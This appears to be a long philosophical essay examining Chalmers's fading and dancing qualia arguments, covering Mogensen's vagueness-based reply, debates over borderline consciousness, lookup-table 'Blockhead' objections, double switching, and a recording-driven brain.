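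Mogensen takes the pattern to extend across much of the brain. He draws on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who thinks that conscious experience involves "a coherent brain-scale assembly" in which distant groups of neurons share information. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture could not be conscious.)

As the surgeons put in chips, Dave's pattern of activity stays the same, because the chips do just what the neurons did. But it becomes less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. There is presumably no exact proportion of neurons that a network needs to count as a brain. After enough replacements, it is indeterminate whether the mixture of cells and chips is a brain, and therefore whether Dave's experience is going on in it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living matter, but not necessarily neurons, can reason the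 same way, because "biological" is vague too.

Nick Bostrom made a similar-sounding suggestion in 2006. He thought that Joe might have experience of the same quality as Dave's but less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen points out that this doesn't answer Chalmers. If the quality stays the same through every reduction in quantity, Robot is conscious too. If it stays the same only until the final replacement, a vivid experience vanishes at that step.

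### Ten systems and five places to draw the line

Whether Mogensen's own suggestion does better depends on what it means for something to be indeterminate. On one common view, a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Supervaluationism is a method for identifying these gaps. People could make a vague word precise in several ways without misusing it, and each way is called a sharpening. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

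In a series of ten systems, Dave is system 1, Joe is system 5, and Robot is system 10, with surgeons replacing a ninth of the neurons at each step. Suppose the ordinary meaning of "brain" lets us draw the line between brains and non-brains after system 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. On the biological theory, every system before the line has Dave's vivid experience and every system after it has none.

| System | Sharpenings on which it has Dave's experience | "It has Dave's experience" |
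| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 5 of 5 | True |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | Neither true nor false |
| 5 (Joe) | 3 of 5 | Neither true nor false |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | Neither true nor false |
| 7 | 1 of 5 | Neither true nor false |
| 8 to 10 | 0 of 5 | False |

Experience vanishes suddenly between systems 5 and 6 only if it is true that system 5 has Dave's experience and system 6 does not. That statement holds on only one sharpening, the one that draws the line after system 5, so it isn't true. The same goes for every other step in the series.

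Experience doesn't fade either. On each sharpening Joe has either all of Dave's experience or none of it, so it is false on all five that he sees a tepid pink. On three of them he has the bright red experience he reports, and on the other two he has no experience and, like Robot, isn't conscious. So it is also false on all five that he is conscious and wrong about how the uniforms look to him. Chalmers can therefore be right that no conscious, rational being could be massively wrong about its experience (F6), even if Robot is unconscious.

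The proportion of sharpenings on which a system has Dave's experience does fall gradually along the series. Some philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, and a supervaluationist can use this proportion to measure them. It is then true to degree 0.8 that system 4 has Dave's experience, to degree 0.6 that Joe does, and so on down to zero. The statement that is true to degree 0.6 is that Joe has an experience *every bit* as vivid as Dave's, not that he has one 60 per cent as vivid.

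Mogensen thus rejects F3, which allows only a sudden loss of experience or a gradual dimming. "By degrees" in F3 could be read to cover degrees of truth, but then F5 would fail, because a gradual loss would not have to include a conscious being who is wrong about practically everything he experiences.

Joe will still wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not see this as a problem, because F6 is a generalisation from observed conscious beings, and there are no uncontroversial cases of borderline consciousness to observe.

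The ten systems suggest that Mogensen takes this a little too lightly. On three of the five sharpenings, Joe is conscious and wrong to think that he is definitely conscious. So it is neither true nor false that a conscious being makes this mistake, whereas it is simply false that one mistakes pink for red. But the mistake is small, like that of a borderline bald man who insists that he is definitely not bald, though he may know exactly how much hair he has.

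### Boundaries that nobody can find

On every sharpening, there is some step at which Joe and his neighbours lose their experience. Supervaluationism therefore implies that vivid experience vanishes at some step, even though this isn't true of any particular step. A reader might suspect that Mogensen has only hidden the sudden disappearance.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. An epistemicist who accepts the biological theory therefore has to accept openly that experience disappears suddenly. On this view, exactly one of the five lines is correct. If it is the one after system 6, then system 6 has a vivid experience of a basketball game and system 7 has no experience at all.

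Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than Chalmers thinks. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil again and again, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil no longer leaves a sentence on the paper. The handwriting gets fainter, but the last sentence still represents the socks as just as bright as the first one did. Philosophers distinguish the content of a sentence, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, here the pencil marks. The vehicle gradually degrades, while the content stays the same until there is no vehicle left.

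Experiences have contents too. Part of Dave's experience might represent a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, though the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that the replacement series might be like the page of handwriting. In that case, the activity that carries the content becomes a worse and worse example of brain activity, but the uniforms look bright to the patient for as long as they look like anything.

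Joe would also find it hard to notice the deterioration. G. E. Moore observed in 1903 that people who try to attend to their experience of blue end up attending to the blue. If it is even difficult to attend to an experience apart from what it represents, a person could understandably miss a change in the experience that doesn't affect what it represents. Joe correctly thinks that his experience represents bright uniforms.

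The comparison with handwriting is imperfect, because faint writing is harder to read, while Joe's mixture of cells and chips works as well as Dave's brain. A closer comparison is a pencil sentence that someone replaces with ink, one stroke at a time. At some point it stops being a pencil sentence, but it still describes yellow socks. Mogensen allows that an unconscious state with similar content might begin when the conscious one ends. So the handwriting comparison shows that vivid content need not fade before it disappears, but only the biological theory gives us a reason to think that too many chips would end the *experience*.

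The epistemicist version also has the surprising consequence that replacing a single neuron ends a whole vivid experience without changing anything the patient thinks or does. An epistemicist can reply that if experience is brain activity, this is no stranger than a statue ceasing to be bronze when one more piece of it is replaced with gold. No law of nature has to be discontinuous for that to happen. But the end of all experience seems a much bigger event than a statue ceasing to be bronze, and people who feel this strongly will probably prefer the version with truth-value gaps.

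### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

That version requires that a being could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to believe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Michael Tye, explains why by comparing consciousness to light, since a dim light is still definitely a light. Simon uses the same comparison in *Vagueness and Zombies*. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but thinks that if it is not completely dark inside, there is definitely some consciousness.

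In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or there are borderline cases. Few people accept that nothing is conscious or that everything is. A sharp line fits badly with most scientific theories, because they base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information. People also evolved from single-celled organisms through very small changes, and it would be strange if consciousness had suddenly appeared with one of them.

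Someone might reply that gradual cooling produces a sudden change when water freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that many properties of water change together when it freezes. You can rest a coin on ice, for example, or cut a block out of it. Nothing like this seems to happen every time consciousness begins, whether in evolution, in a fetus, or as a sleeper starts to dream. If consciousness could begin suddenly while everything else stayed much the same, consciousness would seem to have hardly any effects.

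The first conscious creature might instead have had only a tiny speck of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a luminous penny, but it is hard to say which creature that would be. A lizard has complex vision, so if it consciously sees anything, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same is true of simpler animals, so we end up looking for such minimal experience in things like the thermostat, which Chalmers was willing to credit with experience.

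Borderline consciousness still seems impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel thinks this is because people try to imagine what it would be like, and there is nothing it is determinately like. It is as if they were looking for borderline cases of baldness through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. He offers a possible example from visual perception. People usually see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and usually do not see one shown for 30 milliseconds. For some durations in between, it may be indeterminate whether they consciously see the picture.

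Two philosophers have argued that there are no borderline cases of consciousness because such cases are so hard to imagine. One of them, Michael Antony, sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008) and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, anyone who understands the word "bald" can imagine a row of people with less and less hair, but consciousness has no corresponding property that we can imagine decreasing. On this argument, experiential properties won't do because a being with any of them is already conscious, and physical properties won't do because our concept of consciousness leaves open which ones matter.

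Simon argues that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, "five foot ten" shows why a man is borderline tall in a roomful of European men of ordinary size. Simon then appeals to zombies, beings that are physically just like us but have no experience. If we can conceive of zombies, a complete description of Joe's neurons and chips still leaves it open that Joe is definitely unconscious. So that description does not show that he is borderline, and Simon thinks no other kind would either.

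Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments may only reveal the limits of our concept of consciousness. People in 1500 might have thought there was a sharp line between living and non-living things, and they could successfully talk about life without knowing they were wrong. This seems a good answer on Mogensen's behalf. If the biological theory is true, consciousness in the replacement series depends on the proportion of neurons as baldness depends on the amount of hair, even though nobody could learn this just from understanding the word "conscious". Geoffrey Hall has criticised Antony and Simon on different grounds, which according to Schwitzgebel mainly concern the logic of vagueness and its relation to claims about knowledge.

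Tye has defended both sides. In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post, Schwitzgebel recalls that Tye used to think consciousness was vague. In his 2021 book, Tye argues that all matter has a sharp basic property, which he calls consciousness*, but that it can be indeterminate whether an animal's matter has the right arrangement for the animal to be conscious. This does not help Chalmers much. If silicon has the basic property and the chips preserve the arrangement, Robot is conscious, but that conclusion rests on Tye's theory of matter, not on the claim that Joe's mistakes would be incredible.

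Chalmers could also appeal to dualism. Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that property dualists who think vagueness is a feature of language have to deny that it is ever vague whether something is conscious. Chalmers is a property dualist, so if he accepts that view of vagueness, he has a principled reason to reject borderline cases. But he meant the fading argument to persuade people who are not dualists. Mogensen says that insisting on a sharp boundary here comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so people who think consciousness *is* brain activity have good reason to expect borderline cases.

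Functionalists also have reason to expect borderline cases of consciousness. In one popular theory, a state becomes conscious when it "ignites", meaning the system makes its information available to many other processes at once. Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that an AI system could make information available to some processes and not others, so there might be half-ignitions that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

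David Papineau has proposed a different kind of indeterminacy, which would affect Robot as well as Joe. Suppose a community has a word for whale oil, and traders introduce a petroleum product that looks the same and has the same uses. There may be no answer to whether the old word applies to the new product, because nobody had needed to decide whether the word stood for a substance or for anything with those uses. It might likewise be unsettled whether "conscious" stands for a neural property or for a functional one that has always accompanied it.

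This would add a sharpening on which all ten systems in the series have Dave's experience. Robot would then be a borderline case, and it would be neither true nor false that he is conscious, so neither Chalmers nor his opponents would be right about him. Schwitzgebel sees little room for this kind of indeterminacy because he thinks "conscious" picks out an obvious property that all our experiences share.

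### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order of the replacements has not mattered so far, but it does if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons and no others, the case that invites comparison with Anton syndrome. Someone who thinks that experience is brain activity will be tempted to say that Joe has lost his visual experience and kept the rest. This loss would be determinate, because the surgeons have replaced every visual neuron and left the others in place. Joe would then be conscious but wrong about what he sees, which is the result Chalmers needs for his reductio.

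Mogensen avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism. On this view, activity in one part of the brain produces no experience by itself and contributes to experience only as part of an overall pattern of brain activity that combines information from many regions. Joe's hearing neurons belong to the same overall pattern as his visual chips, so he would not hear the crowd while seeing nothing. If that pattern counts as brain activity, he has all of Dave's experience, including seeing the bright uniforms. If it doesn't, he has none. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience.

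This doesn't have the absurd implication that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex have no experience. Their brains still form a coherent overall pattern that consists entirely of neural activity, though it lacks visual information. Joe's chips still contribute visual information to the whole, so his overall pattern is only partly neural.

Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the view that each particular experience is conscious only because it belongs to a total experience. At any moment, Dave has one total experience that includes seeing the uniforms, hearing the noise and feeling the headache. If a total experience is an overall pattern of brain activity, and the particular experiences are parts of that pattern, then those parts are conscious only because they belong to the whole.

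On this view, a headache can continue while other parts of Dave's experience change. Mogensen compares the headache to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The wave continues, but at each moment it is only a disturbance in whatever carries it. The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness, which is that all of a person's experiences at one time seem to be parts of a single overall experience.

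According to Mogensen, Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism. In 2003, he and Tim Bayne used it to explain the unity of consciousness, though Chalmers has since added some caveats. This is a problem for his argument that Joe would lose his vision and keep the rest of his experience, because that argument requires experience to be separable into parts.

He could give up holism, but Mogensen thinks that one of the best reasons to do so would also weaken the fading argument. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. If Lamme is right, visual experience doesn't depend on a larger whole, but activity confined to that region may not be available to the processes people use to report their experience. Even healthy people could then have experiences they can't accurately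 judge, so F6 would be in doubt for them as well as for Joe. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's reply, but he doesn't need it because he already denies F6.

### What a defender can still answer

Mogensen published his paper at the end of October 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. He says that holism is the easier of his two assumptions to reject fairly, because biological theories of consciousness do not imply it. He also mentions that one could reject it without relying on Lamme, by using Geoffrey Lee's 2014 argument that experiences can have parts that are conscious in their own right. Lee argued that this is compatible with theories on which consciousness depends on sharing information across the whole brain. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, but he does not develop the point.

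A defender could also argue that holism fits badly with the usual reasons for believing a biological theory. Suppose Joe's overall pattern still counts as brain activity after the surgeons have replaced his visual neurons. Then he sees bright red uniforms with silicon circuits, so silicon can carry visual experience as long as there are enough neurons elsewhere. But people who favour biological theories often point to something that happens in and between individual neurons, such as the alternation of electrical and chemical signals. The neurons Joe uses for hearing can't supply this to his visual chips. Someone who thinks experience needs such a mechanism should expect his visual experience to disappear with it, and then has to explain why he doesn't notice.

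Holism also has odd consequences. Suppose that replacing the visual neurons is enough to make it indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, and that the surgeons then unplug the visual chips. The remaining neurons form a smaller pattern with no visual information, like the pattern in a person with damage to the visual cortex. Joe is now definitely conscious and definitely has a headache, so he has become more clearly conscious by losing the use of a large part of his brain. This isn't a contradiction, and a holist can say that unplugging the chips changes the organisation of the whole. But a reader who rejects Joe's mistakes because they are bizarre might well reject this too.

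Even if the holist has a good answer, Mogensen's proposal helps only those opponents of Chalmers who think that experience is a pattern that extends across the brain, that its parts are not conscious on their own, and that the pattern has to be biological. Opponents who think that Joe's experience would actually grow dimmer, or that he would lose one sense at a time, still have to accept that he could be badly wrong about his own experience.

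## Parts that copy only inputs and outputs: whether the argument proves too much

Chalmers allows anything to happen inside the chip that replaces a neuron, as long as the rest of the brain receives the right signals. An opponent can ask why each device should replace only one neuron. The surgeons could replace a thousand neurons with a single device that has the same inputs and outputs as the group, then do the same for the whole visual cortex, and finally for everything between Dave's senses and his muscles.

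By then, only the match between inputs and outputs would remain of Dave's organisation. If his experience survived every step, any system that behaved like Dave in all possible circumstances would have his experiences, however it worked inside. This is behaviourism about consciousness, which most functionalists reject, so if Chalmers's reasoning leads to it, they have grounds to think the reasoning is faulty.

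### A device that looks up its answers

The usual example of a system that behaves like a person but works quite differently comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and sends back the next line. Block used the example to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

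In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version in which a computer running an enormous Excel workbook replaces the brain in a human body. At each moment, the computer searches the first column of the open sheet for the row that matches the current signals from the senses. The second column of that row contains the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The workbook needs many sheets because a single sheet would always give the same response to the same input, so if someone asked twice where the keys were, the body could not reply "I just told you" the second time.

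Philosophers call this being Blockhead. It has all of Dave's behavioural dispositions, but Chalmers thinks it plausible that such a system is not conscious.

### Chalmers's reply about judgment

Chalmers answers the objection in his 1996 book. The fading qualia argument relies on Joe sharing Dave's judgments, because otherwise Joe would not be wrong about his experience. A system that only behaves like Dave need not share them, just as a perfect actor can complain of a headache without believing he has one. If Blockhead makes no judgments, it can lack experience without being wrong about anything, and the same may be true of the systems between Dave and Blockhead.

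This is also why Chalmers requires a fine grain. In 1995 he asked for a description detailed enough to determine a system's behavioural dispositions, but that condition alone would not exclude Blockhead. One could describe Dave's brain as a single component with a vast number of states, and list how each state and input lead to the next state and output. This description determines his behaviour completely, and the workbook realises it too, with the open sheet serving as the state. Several sheets may correspond to one state of the brain. In 1996 Chalmers closed this gap by requiring a grain fine enough to fix judgments, which he proposed to secure by fixing the mechanisms that produce behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

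F5 already depended on judgments, so the requirement is not an arbitrary addition. But nobody knows how much of the mechanism a system has to copy to share Dave's judgments, and the requirement doesn't specify this.

Chalmers adds that he sees no natural way to get from Dave to a look-up table in small steps. If the surgeons have to take large steps, a sudden loss of experience is no longer so implausible. But it seems the surgeons could start with a table that does the job of one neuron, which Chalmers allows, then swap it for a single table that does the job of both that neuron and its neighbour, and go on adding one neuron at a time. Dave's behaviour would stay the same throughout, and so would his judgments, at least until the table reached the parts of the brain that form them.

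### A table in place of the visual cortex

Suppose the surgeons stop once a table has replaced Dave's visual cortex. The rest of his brain is still made of neurons, which receive the signals that the cortex would have sent. Dave watches the game and says that the uniforms are bright red. He means it, because the parts of his brain that form his judgments are working normally. If the table produces no visual experience, he is wrong about every visual experience he thinks he has, though he is right about having a headache and hearing the crowd.

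The reply about the actor doesn't help here. Organisational invariance does not cover this Dave either, because a lookup table has none of the internal structure of a visual cortex. But Chalmers's reasons for F6, the premise that rules out Joe, apply equally to Dave, who is also conscious, rational and attentive. If it is incredible that Joe mistakes a pale pink experience for a bright red one, it is hardly more credible that Dave mistakes having no visual experience for having a bright red one.

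The dancing qualia argument extends in the same way. D5, the premise that the subject makes no new judgment, requires only that the rest of the brain receive the same signals whichever circuit is on, even if the two circuits work differently inside.

So the objection is partly right. If the arguments work, they support a stronger claim than organisational invariance, namely that the inner workings of the visual cortex affect experience only through their effects on the rest of the brain. Chalmers could accept this claim, because his principle makes sharing Dave's organisation sufficient for having his experiences without implying that it is necessary. The claim is also much weaker than behaviourism, because the reasoning stops applying when the surgeons replace the mechanisms of judgment.

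However, the stronger conclusion conflicts with Lamme's view that local brain activity can be enough for a visual experience. A table would have none of this activity, so if he is right, Dave could lose his visual experience without noticing. It would be surprising if a thought experiment could refute such a theory before neuroscientists had finished testing it.

### How large the table would be

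Suppose a small part of the brain has 100 inputs, each of which is on or off at any moment, and that its response depends on the last 20 moments. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns at each moment, so the number of possible histories is

(2¹⁰⁰)²⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰².

A complete table needs a row for each of them. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

| Inputs to the part | Moments that matter | Rows in the table |
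| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 1 million |
| 14 | 20 | 2 × 10⁸⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 100 | 20 | 10⁶⁰² |

The visual cortex has far more than 100 inputs, since each optic nerve contains about a million fibres. Even a single neuron can have thousands of inputs, so the third row of figures rules out a complete table for many individual cells. Chalmers lets a chip look up its outputs, but the table it would need is often too large to fit in the universe. The chip could add up its inputs first and use a much shorter table, but then it would be doing some computation. The gradual route to a table fails for the same reason. If each extra neuron adds one outside input, and 20 moments matter, every step makes the table about a million times longer.

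Pelczar agrees that Blockhead's brain would need more resources than the physical universe contains. A shortage of atoms is not a law of nature, and a larger universe could obey the same laws as this one. But the speed of light is a law. If each of the 10⁶⁰² rows took up only as much space as an atom, the table would be more than 10¹⁹⁰ metres across, and light would need over 10¹⁸¹ seconds to cross it. Dave's remaining neurons need their signals within milliseconds. (Gravity would also have crushed the table long before anyone finished building it.)

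This matters because the fading and dancing arguments concern only nomological possibility. The objection requires a clear case of a system that behaves like Dave but has no experience. If the laws of nature rule out the table, it is not such a case, so it does not count against a principle about which systems are conscious under those laws.

The opponent can use a smaller device instead. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) points out that one could replace a network with either a look-up table or the shortest program that computes the same function. Such a program might do the work of Dave's visual cortex by a method quite unlike the brain's, and no law of nature obviously forbids it. But it is much less obvious that the program would leave Dave without visual experience. The table is a persuasive example because it does so little, which is possible only because it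 is impossibly large.

### How far Zuboff follows the argument

Some philosophers welcome the stronger conclusion. As his 1996 book was going to press, Chalmers discovered that Arnold Zuboff had made essentially the dancing qualia argument for a more ambitious functionalism. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines a surgeon replacing the left half of someone's visual cortex overnight with a gadget made of wires and transistors. The gadget matches the old tissue only in its inputs and outputs.

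The left half of the visual cortex handles the right side of the visual field. The next day the patient reads a page and treats both sides as looking the same. If the right side looked strange, or had vanished, nothing in the patient's speech, memory or imagination could reflect the difference. Zuboff finds this absurd. Replacing only half of the visual cortex makes the case harder to explain away, because a change on one side would clash with the normal colours on the other and in the patient's visual memories. He concludes that the experience must be the same as a matter of logic, whereas Chalmers claims only that the laws of nature make it the same.

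Zuboff then replaces the visual cortex with a hollow shell that sends random signals into the brain. In almost every trial, the result would be chaos. In one of countless trials, the signals happen to be exactly those the cortex would have sent. Zuboff thinks the patient then has the usual visual experience, even though the shell would not have responded properly to a different scene.

But Zuboff doesn't think a lucky shell could replace the whole brain. The body would talk and move like a person for as long as the luck held, but he says it would have no psychological states at all. He rejects behaviourism because many different states of mind can produce the same behaviour, as when someone pretends. He thinks a set of mental functions has to survive, such as speech, memory and voluntary movement, along with the boundaries between them. Visual processing matters only for its effect on these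 functions. He is confident that tiny gadgets could replace all the neurons one by one, because that would leave the functions as they were.

The cases in between are harder to judge. When a shell replaces one hemisphere, Zuboff thinks that the other hemisphere keeps its experience of the whole scene and has the mistaken impression that everything is normal. When a shell neatly replaces one complete function, such as some aspect of movement, he suspects that the shell could still contribute to experience. If so, it is not clear why the surgeons couldn't replace the other functions with shells too, one at a time. Zuboff could say that a set of shells keeps boundaries that a single shell lacks. But then a handful of randomly sparking shells could have a mind, which seems at least as hard to believe as a single such shell having one.

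### Pelczar's liberal view

Pelczar accepts the conclusion that Zuboff avoids, that Blockhead, if it existed, would have the same conscious experience as an ordinary human being. According to his view, which he calls perimetric functionalism, two brains have the same beliefs and desires if they have the same dispositions to produce outputs in response to inputs, and the same activity in the neurons that receive signals from the body and those that send signals to it. What lies between these neurons makes no difference. He identifies beliefs and desires with these input-output properties. He thinks experience is not identical with them, but that the laws of nature guarantee that it accompanies them.

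Pelczar supports the view with a version of the dancing argument. Blocky has a workbook in place of his visual cortex and is otherwise physically just like you. A switch exchanges his workbook with your visual cortex. Flipping it doesn't change Blocky's beliefs, so if his visual experience changed, he would wrongly believe that it had stayed the same. Pelczar thinks the laws of nature rule out such a mistake. After the flip, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was before it, so his visual experience is like yours was. Since his visual experience didn't change at the flip, it was also like yours before the flip.

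Blocky's case is like that of the visual table, and the argument from it is about as strong as Chalmers's own. Pelczar's step from Blocky to Blockhead is harder to justify. Blocky's beliefs stay the same because most of his brain does. Blockhead has no brain parts like these, so Pelczar needs his theory of belief to show that it believes anything.

Pelczar has two main arguments for the theory. One is that beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of belief, and that the brain's input-output properties fit this description. The other is that natural selection shaped brains for thinking and also, primarily, for producing useful behaviour in response to the senses, so thinking must consist in having the right input-output properties. But thinking might instead be how brains produce useful behaviour, just as pushing air downwards is how a wing does what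 it evolved to do, which is keep a bird in the air. Pelczar responds to this sort of objection that his opponents have to show why any particular inner process is necessary.

Pelczar has good answers to several of their suggestions. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Blockhead has no mind because someone wrote down all its possible responses in advance. Pelczar imagines a demon who writes down all of your possible responses before you are born, which would not stop you from thinking. He then lets the demon use the notes to put your brain into each new state at the right moment, and sees no reason why this should deprive you of beliefs. Others object that searching a huge table is absurdly inefficient. Pelczar replies that inefficient thinking may still be thinking, and that human brains are not as efficient as they could be either.

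Chalmers's actor is a harder case for Pelczar. Pelczar says that an atheist who plays a believer on stage still has an atheist's dispositions, because he would deny that God exists once he was at home. But suppose the actor would keep up the performance in every possible situation for the rest of his life. His brain could then have the same input-output properties as a sincere believer's, and Pelczar would have to say that the actor believes in God. Chalmers and Zuboff can say that the actor is still pretending, because of what goes on in his head before he speaks. Most people would probably agree with them, and if they are right, two brains can have the same inputs and outputs without having the same beliefs.

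### Homunculi, populations and slips of paper

The grain reply excludes Blockhead but admits some systems that many people find just as absurd. One is a single homunculus who does the work of Dave's whole brain. In his 1996 book, Chalmers describes him as a demon who dashes around the skull, updating billions of slips of paper according to the states of their neighbours. Each slip lies where a neuron used to be and records the state that the neuron would have been in. Chalmers concludes that this system has Dave's experiences, as would a suitably organised population or, he says in the 1995 paper, a system of water pipes.

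Unlike a look-up table, the slips preserve Dave's functional organisation. Paul and Patricia Churchland once objected that a population simulating a brain would need one person for each possible input to the retina, or about 10³⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ people. Chalmers replies that the inputs have parts, so a retina with 10⁸ cells needs only 10⁸ people, one for each cell, who together can represent every pattern. Similarly, ten neurons with two states each need ten slips, while a table of their joint states needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows.

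Critics such as Searle reject the premise about introspection because they are less certain of it than they are that a demon with some paper does not produce a headache. This is a reasonable way to respond to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Chalmers answers that the demon and the slow pace distract people from what matters. The demon only passes effects from one slip to another, and a simple look-up table could do his job. If he memorised all the slips and rules, there would be two minds in one head. If the process were sped up, the slips would show the same rapid causal interactions as the neurons.

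A critic who allows that silicon chips could be conscious also has to explain why later systems in the series would not be. One suggestion is that a slip, unlike a neuron, does nothing to its neighbours by itself. But if someone changed one slip, the demon would change others as a result, and it isn't clear why it should matter that the effect passes through the demon.

The case is more awkward for Chalmers if the demon merges his slips. He copies two onto one, which has four possible states instead of two, and continues until a single slip carries one enormous number. The number contains the same information as the original slips, and the body behaves as before. However, the system has lost its organisation at the level of neurons and is now close to Blockhead. Chalmers can say that judgment and experience would disappear together as the slips merged, so no system along the way would be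 mistaken as Joe is. But he would then have to believe that whether anyone has a headache can depend on how the demon stores the same information.

### Rewiring the brain in two places

The last objection, which Terry Horgan suggested to Chalmers, is that ordinary rewiring could produce dancing qualia. Suppose a central area of Dave's brain goes into one state when he sees red and another when he sees blue. Surgeons cross the wires leading into the area, so that a blue jersey puts it into the state that used to go with red. They also rewire its outputs, so that the rest of the brain receives what it would have received without the surgery. Dave still calls the jersey blue, but his experience has surely changed from blue to red. If the surgeons switch the wiring back and forth, his experience will dance while his behaviour stays the same. The objector concludes that dancing qualia are not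 so implausible after all.

Chalmers first replies that rewiring the outputs would be extremely difficult. Crossing a red input with a blue one is easy to imagine, but the outputs carry retrieved memories, instructions to muscles and much else, and no simple method would turn each "red" output into the matching "blue" one. The surgeons would probably need a device that simulated what the whole central area would have done with the original input. The simulation would then control Dave, and the central area would be idle.

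His other reply is that double switching preserves behaviour but not functional organisation. The central area is in different states from before, and those states can support new beliefs. Chalmers imagines that he would notice the colours change and try to say so, but would feel "as if some jarring puppeteer was interfering with my actions." The central area would also soon receive signals showing that the body had not carried out the planned actions, which would disturb it further.

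One might object that this needs a central area large enough to have beliefs and plans. Suppose instead that the rewired area is a single component with two states, 0 and 1:

| | Before the rewiring | After the rewiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red jersey | 0, then "red" | 1, then "red" |
| Blue jersey | 1, then "blue" | 0, then "blue" |

This component cannot hold a belief that the colours have changed. But the two arrangements have the same functional organisation, because state 0 now has the causes and effects that state 1 used to have, and a functional organisation does not specify what the states are like in themselves. A functionalist will therefore deny that Dave's experience has changed, and the objector can't insist that it has without assuming that experience depends on something other than functional organisation. So double switching doesn't provide an independent example of dancing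 qualia. Dave may notice the switch if the area is complex, because its organisation changes, and there is no neutral reason to think that the colours have switched if the area is simple enough to be reversed exactly.

Double switching is a harder case for Pelczar, because his view makes the brain's inner organisation irrelevant even when the area is complex. He considers a version in which surgeons put a deep part of someone's brain into the state that normally goes with believing something, and adjust its connections so that the change doesn't affect the rest of the brain. Pelczar says the person's belief has not changed. If it seems to the person on introspection that it has, he compares the introspection to a temperature gauge whose sensor has come loose from the engine. This may be right for an isolated state that no longer does anything. But Chalmers's trapped central area would go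 on recognising colours, forming plans and reacting when they failed. On Pelczar's view, none of that would affect what Dave believed or experienced, as long as the signals to his muscles stayed the same.

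## A brain driven by a recording

A recording of a brain is far smaller than a complete look-up table because it covers only what happened, not everything that could have happened. Suppose surgeons record every firing in Dave's brain during ten seconds of the basketball game. At one spike per neuron per second, the recording contains 860 billion firing times. Three bytes can store each time to the nearest microsecond, so the whole recording is about 2.6 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

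The surgeons put Dave's brain back into the state it was in at the start and feed it the same signals from his eyes, ears and body. It goes through the same ten seconds again. (A living brain is noisy, so the second run would drift away from the first. The surgeons could reproduce the noise too, or start with Robot, whose chips they can reset exactly.)

Before the next run, the surgeons replace one neuron with a device that contains a clock and a list of that neuron's firing times. The device does not respond to its neighbours' signals. It fires at the listed times and releases the same chemicals as the old cell. The old cell would have fired at those times too, so the neighbours receive the same signals they would have received from it. The surgeons replace another neuron before each new run, until 86 billion devices are firing on schedule and none of them responds to any other. In every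 run, Dave's body says "what a bright red" at the same moment.

The simple system in which A copies the input and B copies A shows what disappears. In the recorded run, the input was on.

| | Input on, as recorded | Input off | Input on, but someone holds A off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original A and B | A on, then B on | Both stay off | B stays off |
| Recorded device in place of A | A on, then B on | A on, then B on | B stays off |
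| Recorded devices in place of both | A on, then B on | A on, then B on | B goes on anyway |

The first column of results, which shows what actually happens, is the same in every row. But functional organisation also includes the dependencies tested in the other two columns, and none of them remain by the last row. A single recorded device is enough to stop Dave from being a functional isomorph of his former self. By the end, his body would have kept praising the uniforms even if a fire alarm had gone off in the arena.

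### Trouble at either end

If the final system is not conscious, Dave's experience disappeared during a series of replacements that never changed the firing. Either it vanished when the surgeons replaced one neuron, or it faded while he went on describing it as vivid. Chalmers rejects both possibilities when the replacements are silicon chips, so his opponents can ask why he should accept one of them here.

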